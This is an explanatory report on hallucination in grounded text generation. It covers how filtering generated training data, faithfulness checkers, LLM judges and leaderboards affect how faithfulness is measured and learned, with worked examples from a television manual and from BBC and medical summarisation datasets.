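# Faithfulness to source content: how filtering generated training data affects hallucination

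## Sources, hallucination and training on generated text

In grounded generation, a language model (a program that writes text one small piece at a time) produces text that must be based on a given source. The model may summarise an article or translate a Chinese sentence into English. It may also answer a question using passages that a search step has retrieved from a manual or archive, or turn a table, such as the statistics of a basketball game, into sentences. In all of these tasks the reader expects the output to keep to the source, and researchers call content that the source does not support a hallucination.

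Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, give examples of hallucination from each task. One summary gives 2021 as the year the American regulator approved the first Ebola vaccine, but the source article gives 2019. A match report gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 4 losses, while the source table lists 18 and 5. An English translation adds that Michael went happily and with a friend, although the Chinese sentence means only "Michael went to the bookstore on Thursday". Ji and colleagues describe tolerance for such errors as very low in summarisation and table description, and higher in open-ended conversation, where a system also has to be engaging.

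### Faithfulness and factuality

Faithfulness is the degree to which the source supports an output, while factuality is the degree to which the output is true, whatever the source contains. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a collection of machine-written summaries with human labels, illustrates the difference with an example. If a passage contains the statement "water has a smell", the output "water is odorless" is a hallucination, even though it is true. An output repeating that water has a smell would be faithful but false.

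Being faithful to a source can mean keeping its errors. A translator who corrects the astronomy in a pamphlet about the flat Earth without saying so has done the job badly. Someone asking what a contract provides or what a manual recommends usually also wants to know what the text says, without such corrections.

Each task needs a rule, set in advance, for whether the source or the world takes precedence when they disagree. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) calls this rule a conflict policy. In grounded generation, the source takes precedence. In closed-book answering, the model has no source and relies on what it learned in training, so "hallucination" means a false statement about the world. Liu and colleagues trace the term from machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the original sentence, through summarisation, to its broad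 current sense of fluent falsehood. A claim that a method cuts hallucinations by, say, 40 per cent therefore means little unless the reader knows which sense is being used.

Hallucinations in grounded generation are either intrinsic or extrinsic. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as the wrong date for the Ebola vaccine does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something, like Michael's friend, that the source neither supports nor contradicts. For summaries, the distinction goes back to Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), who counted a hallucination as intrinsic in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* if it misused material from the document, even if it didn't contradict anything outright. Ji and colleagues use contradiction as the test, which is easier to apply.

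The meaning of "extrinsic" in particular varies across the literature. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses it for output that is inconsistent with the model's training data. By this definition, a model trained up to 2023 that names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics is out of date but has not hallucinated. This report always uses "extrinsic" in relation to the source given to the model.

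Extrinsic additions can be true, and researchers disagree about whether that makes them acceptable. Maynez and colleagues accept them in summaries when they are factual and make the summary better, because human writers also bring background knowledge to a text. Ji and colleagues note that most researchers in the literature are warier, because nobody can verify such additions from the source. The dispute matters more when the additions are often true. Those made by the summarisers of 2020 rarely were. Annotators found hallucinations in more than 70 per cent of the machine-written summaries of 500 BBC articles, and over 90 per cent of the extrinsic ones were wrong. In FaithBench, the worst fault annotators found in 21 per cent of the summaries by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, was a "benign" addition, meaning one unsupported by the passage but backed by common knowledge or sound reasoning.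 FaithBench deliberately gathers hard cases, so that figure doesn't estimate how the model behaves in general, but it does show that true additions are common enough for a strict rule against them to remove a good deal of harmless text.

### An example from a television manual

A small invented case makes these distinctions easier to handle. Suppose a television manual contains this passage:

> To set the sleep timer, open Settings, choose Time and pick a delay of up to 180 minutes. When the delay ends, the television goes into standby.

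A customer asks how to make the television turn off at night, and a model answers:

You can set the sleep timer under Settings, then Time. The longest delay is 240 minutes. When the delay ends, the television goes into standby, where it still draws a little electricity.

The answer breaks into four atomic claims, which are statements containing one piece of information each. Assume that the manual describes the television correctly.

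| Claim | Relation to the passage | True of the world? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sleep timer is under Settings, then Time | Supported | Yes | Faithful |
| The longest delay is 240 minutes | Contradicted | No | Intrinsic hallucination |
| The television goes into standby when the delay ends | Supported | Yes | Faithful |
| A television in standby draws a little electricity | Absent | Yes | Extrinsic hallucination, but true |

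Half of the claims are faithful and three quarters are true. The gap comes entirely from the remark about electricity.

Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express the same distinction as two formal rules. Under the faithfulness rule, an answer is hallucinated if it contains any claim that the reference text does not support. Under the factual-correctness rule, it is hallucinated only if it contains a claim that the reference text contradicts, or a specific factual claim that is untrue. The answer about the sleep timer is hallucinated under both rules because it gives the figure of 240 minutes. If it gave 180 instead, it would still be hallucinated under the faithfulness rule, because of the claim about electricity, but not under the factual-correctness rule.

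Valjakka and colleagues devised their rules for general-knowledge questions with short reference answers. They argue that, for these questions, the strict rule wrongly penalises a correct answer for adding a correct detail. They do not make the same argument about summarisation or answering from retrieved passages, where developers often want faithfulness. But anyone who filters training data has to pick one of these rules, and the choice determines whether answers with such added details are kept.

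### How a model learns from targets

Fine-tuning is a further round of training that adapts a general model to a task. The developer assembles pairs, each with an input and a target. For the television manual, the input is the passage together with the customer's question, and the target is the answer that the model should learn to reproduce. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position the model assigns a probability to each possible next token. Training adjusts the model so that the tokens of the target become more probable. *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) includes the usual formula. For an input x and a target with tokens y₁ to y_T, the quantity to minimise, known as the loss, is

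L = − [ log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁) ]

where p is the probability that the model gives to a token, given the input and the part of the target that comes before it.

This formula has no term for whether the source supports the target. Suppose the number after the words "The longest delay is" is a single token, and the model, given the passage, assigns "180" a probability of 0.6 and "240" a probability of 0.05. If the target contains "180", that token adds about 0.5 to the loss (using natural logarithms). If the target contains "240", it adds about 3.0, and training pushes the model harder towards the wrong number than it would towards the right one. Maynez and colleagues made the general point that training summarisers for likelihood does not necessarily reward faithfulness.

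Developers usually also leave the input out of the loss. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers refine language models after their initial training, explains that the model learns from the responses. The manual passage affects the model's predictions, but the model is not directly trained to reproduce it, so fine-tuning teaches the model how to use a source only through the target responses.

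### Where targets come from

People can write the targets. Journalists' summaries and professional translations have long been used this way, although they too contain material their sources do not support.

A stronger model can write them instead. In this procedure, called distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model that trains on its outputs is the student. *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation* (Kim and Rush, 2016) introduced a version for translation, in which a small network learned from the highest-scoring translation that a large network produced for each sentence.

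In self-training, a model learns from its own outputs, to which it already assigns fairly high probability. When this helps, it is usually because a person or program first selects the better outputs or corrects the worse ones. This adds information that the raw outputs lack.

Lewis, White and colleagues (2025), in *Winning Big with Small Models*, used both kinds of generated target on a problem much like the invented one above. They had 684 questions about a Samsung television manual, each with a passage from the manual, but no human-written answers. In one set of experiments, Llama 3 8B, a small openly available model, answered the 534 questions set aside for training. In another, either Llama 3 or the larger GPT-4o wrote new questions and answers from 208 sections of the manual. They always fine-tuned Llama 3, so training on GPT-4o's answers was distillation and training on Llama 3's own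 answers was self-training.

Their missing answers show one reason developers use generated targets. Manuals, reports and articles are plentiful, but few come with thousands of questions and careful answers. *Know When To Fold 'Em* (2026) lists privacy restrictions, the need for expertise, and cost as obstacles to having people write such data.

Generated preference data costs far less than human data. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds. Each example contains two responses to the same input and a label for the better one, which also serves as a fine-tuning target. The paper estimated that a human example costs $1.30, while a generated one costs about 1 cent in general assistance and about 2 cents in summarisation. At those prices, a million summarisation examples would cost $1.3 million from people and a little under $20,000 from models.

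Banerjee and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to summarise and had another model compare each of its summaries with a reference, the summary that a human labeller had picked as the better of two. The model won 72 per cent of the comparisons after training on at most $1,000 worth of generated data, and 59 per cent after training on $13,000 worth of human data. This explains why developers buy generated data but leaves open how faithful the resulting models are, because the figures measure preference, and a judge may well prefer a summary that contains an invented detail. Preferences also vary between people, as two human annotators who judged the same 50 pairs of summaries chose the same winner only 60 per cent of the time.

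Lambert concludes that model-generated responses have "largely won" for instruction data, the pairs of requests and responses used in fine-tuning, except on some of the hardest reasoning problems. He adds that choosing good prompts and filtering the teacher model's responses are crucial for the best results.

### What a filter does

A filter is a rule that keeps, removes or shortens training examples before training begins. To filter for faithfulness, a developer needs a way to decide whether a source supports a claim, and usually uses a checker, a model built or prompted for the purpose. If the checker correctly marks each claim in the sleep-timer answer, the developer can handle the answer in several ways.

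Dropping the example removes the unsupported claims about the 240 minutes and the electricity from the training set, along with two supported claims and the question they answered. The threshold determines which answers are dropped. One rule might reject any answer with an unsupported claim, while another might allow one unsupported claim in four. Both would reject this answer because two of its four claims are unsupported.

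Deleting claims keeps the example but shortens the target. The remaining text is "You can set the sleep timer under Settings, then Time. When the delay ends, the television goes into standby." This is faithful, but the customer no longer learns the longest delay, even though the passage gives it. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) describes a similar procedure that removes incorrect claims from a document and merges the rest into a new one. It checked whether claims in texts such as biographies were true about the world, so a filter of that sort would have kept the claim about electricity.

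Rewriting replaces the bad parts of an answer. The 240 becomes 180, the remark about electricity is removed, and the answer is both faithful and complete. Lewis and colleagues did this to the answers from Llama 3, in one version by hand and in another with GPT-4o. Rewriting is correction, which goes beyond filtering because it adds new text to the training set, and that text can contain errors. When GPT-4o repairs an answer by Llama 3, the student also learns partly from GPT-4o, so any improvement might come from the repair or from GPT-4o being the better writer.

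Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation*, checked generated examples against their sources, then discarded those that failed or generated replacements. They repeated this with generating models of different sizes. The size of the generating model mattered more to the trained model's quality than filtering, although filtering also helped. A developer who changes the generating model and the filter together could easily credit the filter with an improvement that came from the generating model.

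The question is therefore how selecting examples from a fixed pool of generated data affects hallucination in the trained model. Suppose the pool holds 10,000 answers about television manuals and a faithfulness filter keeps 6,000. Comparing a student trained on the 6,000 with one trained on the full pool shows whether the filter was worth using, but not why, because the two students also saw different amounts of data. Separating the effect of selection from the effect of data size requires a third student, trained on 6,000 answers drawn at random from the same pool. Even then, a student may hallucinate less simply because it learned to write shorter answers, so the comparison must also measure how much of each question the answers cover.

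## How faithfulness is scored

A developer comparing a student trained on filtered answers with one trained on unfiltered answers needs a faithfulness score for each. Most scoring methods follow the same steps and differ mainly in who or what judges the claims.

### The share of supported claims

A scorer splits the output into claims and pairs each one with the source. A checker then estimates the probability that the source supports the claim, and the claim counts as supported if this probability reaches a chosen threshold. For an output with n claims, the score is

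S = (s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ) / n

where sᵢ is 1 if the checker's probability for claim i is at least the threshold, and 0 otherwise.

For the answer about the sleep timer, a checker might give a probability of 0.97 to the claim about Settings and Time, 0.03 to the claim about 240 minutes, 0.96 to the claim about standby, and 0.35 to the remark about electricity. With a threshold of 0.5, two of the four claims pass and the answer scores 0.5. With a threshold of 0.3, the remark about electricity also passes and the answer scores 0.75.

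The score also depends on the size of the pieces being scored. The answer has three sentences, and the last one joins a supported claim about standby to an unsupported one about electricity. Scoring each sentence separately would give the answer one third, because only the first sentence is fully supported, while passing or failing the answer as a whole would give it zero.

The developer scores a model either by averaging S over many test outputs or by calculating the share of outputs that contain any unsupported claim, usually called the hallucination rate. The two measures can make the same model look very different. If a model writes 100 answers of ten claims each, with one unsupported claim in every answer, its average score is 0.9 and its hallucination rate is 100 per cent.

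### Human annotation

Researchers test automatic checkers against human judgements, but people can disagree with each other. Lewis and colleagues asked three doctoral students in linguistics to label answers about the Samsung television. The eight labels included hallucination, partial answer, non-answer, and both justified and unjustified forms of "I don't know". All three annotators chose the same label 63 per cent of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, was 0.625. The researchers used the majority label for each answer. When all three annotators differed, which happened in fewer than 1 per cent of cases, they used the most serious label, ranking hallucination as the worst.

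One example in the annotators' instructions shows how hard the task can be. A customer asks whether a television has an antenna output and the VESA hole pattern for wall mounting. The manual passage says only that an antenna cable can be connected. Under the instructions, a response that says yes to both counts as a hallucination because the passage doesn't mention the hole pattern, while the claim about the antenna output is acceptable. But a socket for an antenna cable is normally an input, so a strict annotator could reject that claim as well.

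Annotation is slow and expensive, so researchers reuse labelled collections to train and test checkers. In RAGTruth, people marked the hallucinations in responses by six models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2. The models summarised text, answered questions from passages, and wrote descriptions of businesses from structured data.

### Checkers trained for the task

The oldest automatic checkers still in use are entailment models, which come from natural language inference. An entailment model decides whether the second of two texts follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For faithfulness, researchers usually merge the last two outcomes into "not supported", so the model rejects both the 240 minutes and the remark about electricity.

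*On A Scale From 1 to 5* (Jing, Billa and Godbout, 2024) describes the first version of HHEM, a checker from Vectara. It is a small language model with 184 million parameters, fine-tuned on entailment data, that returns a score between 0 and 1. It accepts at most 512 tokens, and by default the software cuts any excess from the end of the input. The claim being checked comes after the source, so if the source is long, some or all of the claim may be cut off. Jing and colleagues worked around this by splitting the source into overlapping segments, scoring the claim against each one and keeping the highest score. This works when the evidence is in one place, but it is riskier for a claim that combines facts from opposite ends of a document, since no single segment supports all of it.

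Human labels are too scarce to train a good checker on their own, so developers also generate training data. MiniCheck is a family of small checkers trained on examples that larger models wrote for the purpose. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tested a version with 355 million parameters and another with 7 billion. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means answering with the help of retrieved passages.)

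Checkers trained this way depend on the quality of generated data, just like the summarisers and question-answering models they later police. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, tested how much filtering that data helps. They began with public examples, each a document, a claim and a label, and had the reasoning model DeepSeek-V3.2 write its reasoning, an explanation and its own label for each. An example had to pass three filters:

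- DeepSeek's label had to match the label in the original dataset.
- The explanation had to make Llama 3.1 8B, the model they were going to train, assign a higher probability to the correct label.
- The example, when shown to Llama as a demonstration, had to raise the probability of the correct label on at least half of a varied set of other examples.

Filtering cut the training data from 52,000 examples to 28,000. Si and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on the examples that passed, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded its outputs for correct labels, the right format, and explanations that helped a copy of Llama without this training reach the correct label.

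The resulting checker, FaithLens, averaged a macro-F1 of 86.4 across 12 labelled datasets, against 81.2 without the filtering. Macro-F1 is a score, here out of 100, that gives equal weight to recognising faithful claims and hallucinated ones. The label filter mattered most, as removing it alone lowered the average to 83.5. Removing only the variety filter gave 85.0, and removing only the explanation filter gave 85.8. The unfiltered version was trained on nearly twice as much data, so quantity can't explain the gain. A checker trained on 28,000 examples drawn at random would have shown how much of the 5.2-point gain came from the choice of examples.

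MiniCheck averaged 80.7 on the same tests, and GPT-5.2, a far larger general model, averaged 86.1. FaithLens's lead of 0.3 points over GPT-5.2 is too small to mean much, but checking 1,200 examples cost about 10 cents with FaithLens and $15.30 with GPT-5.2. That difference matters to someone who wants to filter millions of generated claims.

### Language models as judges

A general language model can also check faithfulness if a prompt gives it the source, the output and instructions. FActScore, a method from 2023, uses language models to split a response into atomic claims and check each one against a reference text. The score is the share of claims that the text supports. Lewis and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini as the checker and the television manual as the reference, so their scores measure faithfulness. The same procedure would come closer to measuring factuality if the reference were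 a general encyclopaedia.

Other judges grade the output as a whole. Jing and colleagues wrote a rubric for scoring texts from 1 (highly unfaithful) to 5 (highly faithful), and asked the judge to explain its reasoning. They tried it on customer-service summaries, hotel reviews and property descriptions from the travel business, and on versions of these with errors inserted by GPT-4o. For example, one original sentence gave the price of a booking as 1,078.84 Canadian dollars. The intrinsic error changed the amount, and the extrinsic error added that this was roughly the price of a new iPhone 14.

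GPT-4 did best overall, while two smaller models made opposite mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B gave every text a 3 or lower, including the sound ones. Claude 3 Haiku scored the sound texts almost perfectly but also passed many of the inserted errors, so it would have looked excellent if Jing and colleagues had tested only sound texts. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, but testing with both known errors and sound texts is a good way to check any new judge.

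The rubric itself caused some of the mistakes. It required judges to reject adjectives with no basis in the source, but the model writing the property descriptions was allowed to use expressive ones. A judge following the rubric would mark down a description for calling an apartment "cozy," even though the developer was happy with the word.

### Agreement with people on hard cases

Tamber and colleagues compared checkers on four collections with human labels. The first, from AggreFact, has summaries by models built before ChatGPT. The second has the summaries from RAGTruth, and the third, from TofuEval, has summaries of meetings. The fourth, FaithBench, has hard cases in which existing checkers disagreed about a summary. Ten models wrote its summaries, which cover 75 articles.

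The table gives the balanced accuracy of four checkers when they judged whole summaries. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries that a checker accepts and the share of hallucinated summaries that it flags. Random guessing gives 50 per cent.

| Checker | AggreFact | RAGTruth | TofuEval | FaithBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHEM-2.1, open version (110 million parameters) | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
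| MiniCheck (7 billion parameters) | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted to reason first | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning setting | 82.1 | 79.8 | 69.2 | 68.8 |

On FaithBench, the two small checkers barely beat guessing. The comparison is somewhat unfair to HHEM and GPT-4o, because FaithBench used both to find articles that caused disagreement. But MiniCheck also did badly, and it wasn't used in the selection. Newer judges do better on ordinary cases. In tests by Si and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored ten points higher than GPT-4o. Those tests didn't include FaithBench, so they don't show how much of the improvement carries over to cases chosen for their difficulty.

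Splitting summaries into claims before checking them had mixed effects. It raised HHEM's accuracy on FaithBench from 52.6 to 66.7 per cent, but lowered the larger MiniCheck's average over the four collections from 73.5 to 71.2. When Si and colleagues had GPT-4.1 break the claims in their tests into smaller ones, none of the ten checkers' scores changed by more than half a point. A developer who wants to delete bad claims from a target answer still has to split it, because a verdict on the whole answer doesn't identify which claims to remove.

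Tamber and colleagues then built FaithJudge, which gives the judge other summaries of the same article before it assesses a new one. With these summaries, the judge receives the hallucinations that people marked in them, a label for each hallucination, and the relevant parts of the article. On FaithBench, o3-mini received nine annotated summaries and judged the tenth. Its balanced accuracy rose from 68.8 to 84.0 per cent.

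This figure covers only summaries that most annotators labelled either as consistent with the article or as containing an unwanted hallucination. FaithJudge flagged 322 of the 396 with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. It flagged only 34 of 84 benign additions. A developer who applies the strict faithfulness rule would want all 84 flagged.

A judge's errors distort the measured hallucination rate. FaithJudge caught about 81 per cent of the bad summaries and wrongly flagged about 13 per cent of the good ones. If a model hallucinated in 10 per cent of its summaries, a judge with those error rates would report about 20 per cent, mostly false alarms. If training then cut the true rate to 5 per cent, the judge would report about 17 per cent, so halving the hallucinations would look like a minor improvement. Error rates should be lower on ordinary summaries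 than on FaithBench, but false alarms make up more of the reported rate as models improve.

FaithJudge also needs human annotations of other outputs for the same source, so it suits a fixed test in which many models summarise the same articles. It is of little use for filtering newly generated data, where every source is new and has no annotated outputs.

Some of the labels are also unreliable, so even a perfect checker would appear to make mistakes. Si and colleagues used cleaned versions of their benchmarks because earlier researchers had found that 9.1 per cent of the original examples were ambiguous and another 6.6 per cent were mislabelled.

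### Public leaderboards

Vectara, which sells software for answering questions from documents, runs the best-known public ranking of hallucination in summaries. Each model summarises the same articles, and HHEM scores every summary. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5.

By late 2025 the leading models' scores were close together, so Vectara replaced its roughly 1,000 articles with more than 7,700 new ones. The new articles run to as many as 32,000 tokens and cover fields such as law, medicine, finance and technology. About half are complex texts, such as a reference manual on a chip's start-up settings. Vectara instructs models to use only the passage, infer nothing, and keep the summary to a fifth of the original length or less. Models may decline if the text is unreadable or insufficient. Vectara keeps the articles private to make it harder for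 developers to train on them.

Hallucination rates rose on the new articles and were higher for long and complex texts. In the launch results, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, had the lowest rate at 3.3 per cent. Google's much stronger Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 per cent, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10 per cent. Developers have since released newer versions of these models.

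Stronger models may score lower than smaller ones because they draw more inferences, which the prompt forbids even when they are correct. The score doesn't separate a sound inference from an invented date, so it doesn't show on its own that smaller models are more faithful. The checker may also handle some writing styles worse than others. A ten-point difference probably reflects a real difference in how the models summarise, but a difference of one or two points could easily come from the checker.

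The leaderboard also changes over time. DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a directory entry for the project, lists more than 100 models, HHEM-2.3 as the checker, and May 2026 as the last update. One model's score on the old articles can't be compared with another's on the new ones. New models can take a while to appear. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) noted that the May results on the new articles didn't yet include Claude Opus 4.8 or Gemini 3.5 Flash.

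The CodingFleet page also reports the Omniscience Index, which measures how well models answer factual questions and when they admit to not knowing. Both rankings have a column for hallucination, but the index does not measure whether a model keeps to a document.

FACTS Grounding, another public ranking, tests responses to long documents. Its designers combined the verdicts of three judge models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, to limit any judge's bias towards its own outputs. Tamber and colleagues tested for this bias by having three models judge their own and one another's responses with the FaithJudge method, using 511 responses from each. They found little sign of it in the rankings. Llama 4 Maverick ranked itself last, and Gemini 2.0 Flash ranked itself just behind o3-mini.

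The totals varied far more between judges than the order did. For the same 511 responses by o3-mini, Gemini flagged 29 as hallucinated, o3-mini itself flagged 64 and Llama flagged 94. The hallucination rate for o3-mini is therefore 6, 13 or 18 per cent, depending on the judge.

The task affects the hallucination rate just as much. With o3-mini as the judge, GPT-4o hallucinated in 5 per cent of its answers to questions about RAGTruth passages, 20 per cent of its descriptions from structured data and 40 per cent of its FaithBench summaries. A hallucination rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the task and the checker.

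### Lists, refusals and short answers

Even a checker that judges every claim correctly can produce a misleading score if the claims are extracted badly from the response. Lewis and colleagues found an example in GPT-4o's five numbered steps for getting remote support for a television. FActScore split the response into sentences and then into claims, but the numbering disrupted this and produced claims such as "The number for the contact center is 1" and "The PIN number is 5". The checker marked both as false, although GPT-4o had made neither claim. It also rejected the correct instructions to select Home and Settings.

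Extracting claims from the whole response at once gave eight sensible claims instead of 19 fragments. The original method would have made distillation look less faithful than self-training partly because of formatting, since GPT-4o and the student trained on its answers used lists more often than the other models.

Splitting can also remove context. Jing and colleagues scored the sentences of good texts one at a time. GPT-4 gave the lowest grade to 6.8 per cent of the 1,393 sentences, mainly because they lacked information that the rest of the text supplied. A filter that scored sentences individually would delete good material.

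Another problem is that FActScore can give a correct abstention a low score. When asked how to turn on the television by voice, one model replied that the section didn't mention this, only how to use the power button. FActScore split this correct response into two claims and gave it 0.5. Lewis and colleagues relied on human labels instead of FActScore for their harder test set because many of its questions had no answer in the manual.

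When a model abstains and makes no claims, the formula divides zero by zero, so each developer has to choose how to score the response. Scoring it as 1 rewards a model that refuses everything, while scoring it as 0 penalises honest refusals. Vectara leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate and separately reports how many articles each model summarised. Suppose a model would hallucinate on 3 of 60 easy articles and 12 of 40 hard ones. If it summarises all 100, its hallucination rate is 15 per cent. If it refuses the hard ones, the rate drops to 5 per cent, and only its answer rate of 60 per cent reveals the refusals.

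Short answers also have an advantage. The sleep-timer answer would score a perfect 1 if it stopped after its first sentence, though the customer would learn much less. The effect is stronger for hallucination rates based on whole answers. If each claim independently has a 5 per cent chance of being unsupported, about 40 per cent of answers with ten claims will contain a hallucination, compared with about 19 per cent of answers with four. A student can therefore halve its measured hallucination rate by making fewer claims, even if each claim is as likely to be unsupported as before. Copying sentences from the source also raises the score.

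Human labels can also cover completeness. Lewis and colleagues' annotators could mark an answer as partial, so a student model would not have received full marks for a short answer that left out important steps.

### Filtering and evaluating with one checker

A developer with a good checker will be tempted to use it both to filter the training data and to score the student. This makes the result look better than it is, because the evaluation can't detect the errors the filter missed.

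Suppose a pool of generated answers contains 10,000 claims, of which 1,000 are unsupported, and the checker raises no false alarms. It catches 800 of the unsupported claims and misses 200, all of them plausible background remarks like the one about a television drawing electricity in standby. After the developer deletes the 800, about 2.2 per cent of the remaining claims are unsupported, but a second pass with the same checker would find none. A student trained on this data learns to avoid the kinds of hallucination that the checker catches and to keep making the remarks it misses. The same checker then gives the student a very good score. Some of the improvement is real, since 800 bad claims were removed from the training data, but the score doesn't show how many hallucinations of the kind the checker misses remain.

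Using two related models reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Lewis and colleagues used GPT-4o to clean most of their training data and GPT-4o-mini to score the students, but both models come from the same company and may well overlook similar errors. A checker built differently would be a stronger test, and a sample of human labels would be stronger still. Lewis and colleagues also had people label 100 answers from each model, and the student with the highest FActScore had the fewest hallucinations by the human count.

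## Unsupported content in human-written training targets

Most large summarisation datasets reuse text written for other purposes, because few people write summaries to train a summariser. XSum, a collection of 226,711 BBC articles, uses the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. The journalist wrote that sentence to start the story, and often included facts that the rest of the article doesn't repeat.

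Flores and Cohan (2024), in *On the Benefits of Fine-Grained Loss Truncation*, give examples of targets with details missing from the source. One XSum target attributes flooding in southern Scotland to Storm Frank, but the storm's name appears nowhere in the source. Another gives Belfast as the location of an arson attack on two tourist buses, while the source mentions only a Holiday Inn in Hope Street. They found a similar problem in a dataset from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. Its targets are plain-language summaries of technical abstracts, and some contain the phrase "The evidence is current to" followed by a date that the abstract doesn't give.

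Medical notes have the same problem because a doctor knows more about a patient than any one document contains. In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) used the instructions that doctors at a Boston hospital wrote for patients going home. The source for each text was the section of the notes describing the hospital stay. Two medical students in their final years of training found 286 hallucinations in 100 of these texts. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that most are not medical errors. The doctor may have taken a fact from another part of the record, or may have known it without having written it down before.

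In all these cases, the additions were probably true and useful to the original reader. They became hallucinations when someone paired the text with a source that doesn't contain them.

### What a model learns from these targets

Suppose that 30 per cent of the plain-language summaries in a training set give a date for the evidence, and that nothing in the abstracts indicates which ones do. If the model adds a date with probability p, the average loss from this one choice is

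L(p) = − [ 0.3 log p + 0.7 log(1 − p) ]

The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when the model adds a date 30 per cent of the time, which is how often the human writers did. A more cautious model that adds a date only 1 per cent of the time has a loss of 1.39, so training pushes the model towards the human rate.

The model then has to pick a date. The human writers knew the date of their search for evidence, but the model can draw only on the dates in its training targets. If 20 dates are equally common there, its choice will be wrong 95 per cent of the time. The model has learned to add a date, as the writers did, but lacks the information they had, which helps explain how true additions in the targets can produce mostly false ones in the output.

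Flores and Cohan show that three models trained on the Cochrane data gave different dates for the evidence in one review of a treatment in pregnancy. One gave February 2019, another gave September 2016, and the third gave both May 2017 and March 2017 in the same summary.

A few odd targets can also have a large effect. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, point out that the loss has no upper limit, so it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to even one target. The model therefore has to give some probability to every kind of addition in the data.

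### The BBC summaries

In 2020, Maynez and colleagues measured how common unsupported content was in XSum. They took 500 articles from the test set and collected five summaries of each, one by the journalist and four by models trained on XSum. Three trained annotators marked the unsupported words in every summary. Paraphrases and sound inferences from the article did not count as unsupported. A summary counted as hallucinated if all three annotators had marked at least one word.

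| Writer of the summary | Intrinsic (%) | Extrinsic (%) | Either (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalist | 7.4 | 73.1 | 76.9 |
| Recurrent network that can copy words | 19.9 | 63.3 | 75.3 |
| Convolutional network | 17.7 | 71.5 | 78.5 |
| Transformer trained only on XSum | 19.1 | 68.1 | 79.3 |
| Transformer first trained on general text | 16.9 | 64.1 | 73.1 |

Maynez and colleagues found that more than three quarters of the summaries written by journalists contained something the article didn't support, and that the best model hallucinated slightly less often than the journalists. The researchers presumed that the journalists' additions were true and did not check them.

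The flawed targets don't explain all of the models' hallucinations. Intrinsic hallucinations were more than twice as common in the models' summaries as in the journalists', so the models were also misreading articles. The study also can't show how much better the models would have done with clean targets, because all four learned from the same flawed ones, and measuring the difference requires an experiment that changes the targets.

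### Filtering in 45 languages

Aharoni, Narayan and colleagues (2023) ran such an experiment in *Multilingual Summarization with Factual Consistency Evaluation*. They used XL-Sum, a dataset of about a million BBC articles in 45 languages that also uses opening lines as summaries. They checked the summaries with an entailment model fine-tuned on English examples and a smaller set in 15 languages. The model estimates the probability that an article supports its summary, and they counted a summary as supported if that probability was above 0.5.

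On average, 41 per cent of the training summaries in a language passed the checker's test for consistency with their articles. The share was 60 per cent in English but only 28 per cent in Punjabi, and it was below half in 38 of the 45 languages.

Aharoni and colleagues used these verdicts in two ways. The first was to train only on the examples that passed. The second was to keep every example but put a marker in front of each article showing whether its summary had passed. A model trained this way can learn to associate each marker with a style of summary, and at test time they always supplied the marker for supported summaries. This method discards no data, but examples the checker misjudged stay in the training set with the wrong marker.

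To control for data size, they also trained a model on a random sample with the same number of examples in each language as the filtered data.

They chose which saved version of each model to test using either the checker's score or ROUGE, which measures how much a summary's wording overlaps with the human one. They recruited 388 bilingual raters to judge summaries of 100 articles in each language, with three raters per summary. The table gives averages over all the languages.

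| Training data | Version chosen by | Passed by the checker (%) | Fully supported, by human rating (%) | Good summary, by human rating (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | ROUGE | 64.3 | 44 | 37 |
| All examples | Checker | 67.8 | 47 | 40 |
| Filtered | ROUGE | 72.2 | 46 | 39 |
| Filtered | Checker | 76.5 | 52 | 45 |
| All, with markers | ROUGE | 72.2 | 49 | 41 |
| All, with markers | Checker | 71.4 | 47 | 40 |
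| Random sample | ROUGE | 69.6 | Not rated | Not rated |
| Human summaries | – | – | 31 | 27 |

The best filtered model produced fully supported summaries 52 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for the ordinary model. Part of this gain came from using the checker to choose which saved version of the model to use, which by itself raised the ordinary model to 47 per cent. Filtering added five percentage points when the checker was used to choose both models' saved versions, and two points when it was used for neither.

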